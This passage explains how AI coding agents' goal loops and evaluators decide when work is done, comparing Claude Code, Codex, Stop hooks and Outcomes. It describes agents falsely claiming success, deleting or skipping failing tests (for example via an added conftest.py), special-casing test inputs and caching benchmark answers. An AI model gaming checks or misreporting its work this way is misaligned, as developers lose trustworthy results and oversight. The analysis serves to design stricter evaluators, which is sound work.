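According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user types the command followed by a condition:

```
/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean
```

(A lint step scans code for likely mistakes.) The condition is also the first instruction, so the model, Claude, starts work at once. It works for one turn, which runs from a prompt to the reply that would normally hand control back to the user and may include many tool calls. Claude Code then sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one of Anthropic's Haiku models. This evaluator gives a short reason and one of three verdicts:

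- *Not yet met*: Claude Code starts another turn and passes the reason to Claude as guidance.
- *Met*: Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- *Impossible*: Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator cannot call tools, so it can't run a test or open a file and sees only what Claude's work has added to the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, and to state a check, such as "`npm test` exits 0", and any constraints, such as "no other test file is modified". The evaluator can read the test results if Claude runs the tests, but if Claude only writes that they pass, the evaluator can either accept the claim or answer "not yet met" and ask for the output.

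An error can also end or pause a goal. Claude Code clears the goal if the user has to fix the problem, such as an empty credit balance. After a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, it retries up to three times and then pauses the goal. At a usage limit, it pauses the goal immediately. If Claude answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool, Claude Code returns control to the user but leaves the goal set. A paused goal is suspended in the earlier sense, because its condition stays on record.

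### Codex's self-audit

Codex also stores the goal outside the model's context. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists separate requests for setting, reading and clearing the goal of a thread (one conversation with the agent). When a turn ends and the user has typed nothing new, the harness checks whether the goal is still active and within its budget. If so, it starts another turn with a prompt that repeats the objective. After a turn without tool calls, the harness does not automatically start another.

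The goal ends successfully when the working model marks it complete. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model may do this only after comparing the objective with concrete evidence, such as test results or changed files, and not because it believes the work is probably done. Vaughan's *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026) adds that the model must turn the objective into a list of deliverables and match each one to evidence, and that it may not treat passing tests as proof of completion when the objective requires more.

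But the harness instructs the same model that did the work to audit it, and accepts the result. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition, so it also stops when that confidence is mistaken.

Setting a goal in Codex therefore helps most with agents that stop too early, as many did in EvoLink-Bench. It helps less with agents that falsely report success, because a model that skipped the check before its final reply may also do the audit badly.

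The goal can have a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) found that the harness in the April code counted tokens and changed the goal's status to "budget-limited" when they ran out. The model then has to summarise its progress and name the next useful step. OpenAI states that reaching the budget does not count as completing the objective. If the goal is to bring a web shop's response time below 120 milliseconds and the budget runs out at 135, the record shows that the goal was not achieved.

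The April version had no status for a goal that was stuck. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* describes a later version in which the model can report a goal as blocked. udecode's *autogoal*, a third-party set of instructions for Codex goals, allows this only when an obstacle has come up repeatedly and the model can make no useful progress. Difficulty and a spent budget do not count as being blocked. OpenAI advises users to write a "blocked stop condition" into the goal, for example that Codex should stop and report what it tried if the benchmark cannot run.

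### Stop hooks and Outcomes

A Stop hook is a check in Claude Code's settings that runs each time Claude finishes a turn. The `/goal` command is a Stop hook that lasts for one session and uses a model to check the goal condition. A user can instead write a Stop hook that runs a script, which can run tests or query a database regardless of what the conversation contains. This hook applies to every session in its scope, so it suits conditions that all the work in a project should meet.

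Outcomes is a beta feature of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer supplies a description of the wanted result and a rubric, a list of criteria for judging it. After each round of work, a grader with its own context judges the result and explains which criteria the result fails, and the agent then revises its work. The agent gets three rounds by default and at most twenty. If it uses them all, the service reports that it stopped because it reached the limit.

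The grader can inspect the work directly. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) explain that each round has a fresh grader with the same model and tools as the agent that did the work, but without access to that agent's reasoning. In their example, an agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. One criterion asked for a charging company's net profit or loss, cited to its most recent annual or quarterly filing with the US securities regulator.

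The grader rejected the first draft because it cited a news article for the loss and gave no figure for demand charges, the fees that stations pay for their peak power use. It also rejected the second draft, which cited a document on the regulator's website that the grader identified as a press release. The grader passed the third draft about 13 minutes after the agent started.

The grader may still have passed the brief too early. The run took place in May 2026, but the accepted filing covered 2024 and was probably not the most recent, since listed companies in the United States normally report every quarter. The rubric also required each quotation to support its claim, but the quotation for the loss was only the heading of the table that contains the figure. The grader had the rubric and the tools to check both points, so giving an evaluator access to the evidence does not guarantee a correct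 verdict.

### Comparison with Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*)

All these features store a condition separately from the steps, as CAN's goal construct does. The table lists each feature's equivalent of the success condition, the plans and the failure condition.

| | *s* | *P* | *f* | Who decides, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | A formula | Plans written in advance | A formula | The interpreter, from the belief base |
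| `/goal` in Claude Code | A sentence | Steps the model chooses as it works | None, but the evaluator can answer "impossible" | A second model, from the conversation |
| `/goal` in Codex | The text of the goal | Steps the model chooses as it works | Optional wording in the goal, or a "blocked" report | The working model, from its context and whatever it looks up |
| Stop hook with a script | The script's test | Steps the model chooses as it works | Only what the script's author adds | The script, from files and other systems |
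| Outcomes | The rubric | Steps the model chooses as it works | None for an impossible task | A second model with tools, from the finished work |

In Outcomes, the result "failed" means that the rubric does not fit the work, for instance because it contradicts the description. An agent with an impossible task would normally use up its rounds instead.

The match is weakest when the goal condition is a sentence instead of a formula. Whether `at(parcel7, room214)` follows from a belief base has one answer, but "the lint step is clean" does not specify whether warnings are allowed, so an evaluator might accept them after one turn and reject them after the next. However, sentences let the user state conditions that no belief base could express, such as "the error messages are polite".

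Claude Code's evaluator checks the condition against the conversation, which contains both real test results and Claude's statements that the tests pass, so it has to distinguish between them. It also cannot detect that a colleague broke the tests after Claude last ran them.

CAN checks its conditions before every step, whereas these harnesses check only between turns. They are closer to van Riemsdijk and colleagues' agent, which checks its goal only when a plan ends. If the tests pass halfway through a turn and Claude keeps editing, it may break them again before the harness checks the condition. Claude Code also postpones the evaluation while a helper agent or a background command is still running. Because the first evaluation comes after the first turn, Claude starts work even if the condition is already true. The shop's refund agent could therefore issue a second payment in that turn,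 unless the model first looks up whether the refund has already been made.

The "impossible" verdict replaces *f* with a model's judgment. The evaluator can detect an obstacle that no programmer foresaw, such as the incinerator in the parcel example, but it can also be wrong after any turn. If it wrongly returned "impossible" in 1 per cent of its evaluations, independently each time, a goal that needed twenty turns would have an 18 per cent chance of being wrongly abandoned. Claude Code keeps the evaluator's reason with the failed goal, so a user who disagrees with it can set the goal again.

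Claude Code and CAN also differ in how they handle time limits. Claude Code has no separate setting for the number of turns, and Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. This puts the limit into *s*. Read literally, the whole condition is then true after twenty turns even if the tests still fail, so the evaluator could answer "met" and the harness would record an achieved goal. In CAN, a programmer would put the limit into *f*, and the goal would fail. Codex and Outcomes avoid the confusion by reporting an exhausted budget as a separate result.

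### One coding task, three evaluators

Suppose the building's parcel software drops the final letter of a room number, so parcels for room 214B go to room 214. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this and sets the condition "all tests in tests/labels pass, and no test file has changed". The tests include four labels with letters: 214B, 310A, 112C and 405B.

The working model could decide whether the condition holds, as in Codex. A second model could decide by reading the transcript, as in Claude Code. Or a Stop hook could run a script:

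```
git diff --quiet a41f2c -- tests/labels && pytest tests/labels
```

The first command fails if the test files differ from version `a41f2c`, which the developer saved before the agent started. The second runs the tests. The table shows how each evaluator would deal with six possible errors.

| Error | Working model | Second model | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never ran the tests, and they fail | Catches it if it runs them before reporting | Catches it if it insists on seeing the output | Catches it |
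| The tests passed, but a later edit broke them | Catches it if it runs them again | May notice that the edit came after the test run | Catches it |
| The agent ran the tests on an old copy of the project | Probably misses it | May notice the wrong folder in the command | Catches it |
| The agent deleted a failing test | May overlook the constraint | Catches it if the transcript shows the deletion | Catches it |
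| The new code recognises only the four labels in the tests | May admit it | May object if it reads the code | Misses it |
| Real labels say "214-B", and no test includes a hyphen | Catches it only if it looks at real labels | Misses it | Misses it |

The working model can look up anything it needs, but its audit may rely on the same mistaken assumption as its work. The second model is not biased by having taken the earlier steps, but it can check only the record of them. The script catches the first four errors every time because it doesn't depend on the agent's account or on anyone's attention. It misses the fifth because the condition is true in that case.

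The script also has gaps. `git diff` ignores new files that nobody has added to the project's version history, so the agent could add a `conftest.py` file, which pytest loads automatically, and use it to skip the failing tests. Pytest would then finish without an error. The developer can guard against this by running a separate copy of the tests that the agent cannot change. Adding a label the agent has never seen, such as 118D, can catch the special-case code.

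A script can also reject good work. If a test needs a network service that is down, the script fails and the harness sends the agent back to change correct code. A model that reads the error message may identify the connection as the problem. The two kinds of evaluator complement each other because the script tests what the developer can define, while the model compares the changed code with the request. If the script accepts 10 per cent of bad solutions and the model accepts 40 per cent, with independent errors, requiring both to accept lets through 4 per cent. But if each accepts 95 per cent of good solutions, the pair accepts only about 90 per cent, so the agent does more unnecessary work.

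### Confident wording

A language-model evaluator can wrongly accept a confident report, as most of Advani's judges seem to have done. The risk depends on how much of the evidence the working agent wrote, and it is highest in designs like the one described in Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, where a small judge model checks whether the agent's last response satisfies the goal. Claude Code's evaluator also receives the tool results.

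Repeated evaluation lets more false success claims through. Suppose 27 per cent of an agent's success claims are false, as with Claude Opus 5 in Lyu and colleagues' reference harness, and an evaluator accepts 95 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones. After one evaluation, about 13 per cent of the accepted claims are false. But the harness sends the agent back after each rejection, and the agent may claim success again without fixing anything. If it always does this and the evaluator judges each claim afresh, the evaluator will have accepted 87 per cent of the false claims after four evaluations, and the share of accepted claims that are false rises to 24 per cent. The agent also receives the reason for each rejection, which it can use either to improve the work or to write a more convincing report.

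The benefit need not disappear like this, because real agents repair some of their failures and an evaluator that has detected a specific fault may keep detecting it. The calculation mainly shows that a loop needs a stricter evaluator than a single check does.

A developer can make the evaluator stricter by specifying what counts as evidence. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default. If the rubric requires only that a brief cover demand charges, the grader can pass it after finding a paragraph on the subject, but if the rubric requires a dollar figure or a share of operating costs, the grader has to find one. A script avoids the problem because it does not read the agent's report.

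### Satisfying the condition but not the intention

A reliable evaluator still tests only the condition it receives, so it would have accepted the runs in ImpossibleBench that passed by cheating.

One of OpenAI's example goals is to reduce a shop's checkout response time to less than 120 milliseconds for 95 per cent of requests, as measured by a benchmark, while keeping the correctness tests passing. An agent could meet this goal by storing answers to the benchmark's requests in advance, but real customers would wait as long as before. OpenAI's more detailed version limits the agent to the checkout service, the related tests and the benchmark's fixtures (its fixed test data). It does not forbid changing the fixtures, so an agent could also make the benchmark easier.

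A goal loop can make an agent more likely to take such shortcuts. An agent that would otherwise have stopped and reported failure has to continue until the condition is true, and a shortcut may be the only way it can find. It therefore needs an accepted way to stop without success. Codex's "blocked" status could serve this purpose, like the option in ImpossibleBench to refer a task to a person. In Claude Code, the working model cannot end a goal as impossible by itself, so it has to explain the obstacle, and the evaluator decides whether the goal is impossible.

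Agents could take the same shortcuts without a goal condition, and a written condition at least lets a person look for gaps and close them. Nowicki and Bhat's rubric forbids an agent from replacing a dead web page with a copy from another site. A developer can also measure the response time with real requests that the agent has not seen. These measures make shortcuts harder, but each protects only against shortcuts that somebody thought of.

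### Tasks without a clear condition

For many tasks, nobody can write down in advance exactly what would count as success. OpenAI advises against using a goal when the success condition is vague, as in "make this better". An ordinary prompt followed by a person's review is the better choice for such tasks, whatever features the harness has.

For some tasks, a person can recognise a good result but not define it. Anthropic suggests giving Claude an example of good work, asking what makes it good, and turning the answer into a rubric. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar approach in Spiral, a customer's writing tool, which scores each draft against a set of editorial principles and the user's voice and returns only the drafts that pass. Such a rubric still depends on a model's judgement, and two graders may disagree about the same draft.

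A condition that covers only part of the goal can also help, provided that the harness uses it only to detect unfinished work. For example, if a report must cite a source for every figure, a missing citation shows that the report is unfinished, but a report with every citation in place may still not be good. The harness can therefore send the agent back to work when the condition is false, and ask a person to review the report when it is true.

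A user can also change the goal to one that the agent can finish. OpenAI describes using Codex to reproduce the results of *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper. An exact reproduction was impossible because the random seeds and trained models behind the published results were unavailable. The goal was therefore the strongest reproduction that the evidence allowed, with a report that separated reproduced results, approximate ones and those that remained blocked. Codex could honestly complete this goal without reproducing every result, so the status "complete" would show that the investigation was finished but not how much of the paper Codex had reproduced.

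### Measuring the effect on false success

Success rates alone do not show whether these evaluators reduce false success. According to cozypet, Anthropic found in internal tests that Outcomes raised task success by ten percentage points over standard prompting, with the largest gains on hard problems. With more successes, agents have fewer failures to misreport, so false claims may also have become rarer. But the figure does not measure how many unsuccessful results the grader passed. Some of the gain may also come from extra attempts, since Outcomes gives the agent up to three rounds by default.

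A controlled test would run the same tasks with the same model in three ways: a single attempt, several attempts without an evaluator, and several attempts with an evaluator's verdict between them. The second is needed to separate the evaluator's effect from that of the extra attempts. A program hidden from both the agent and the evaluator would test the final state, as in Lyu and colleagues' robot experiments. The test should also count the finished tasks that the evaluator rejected and the achievable ones that it declared impossible, since an evaluator that never accepted anything would have no false successes.
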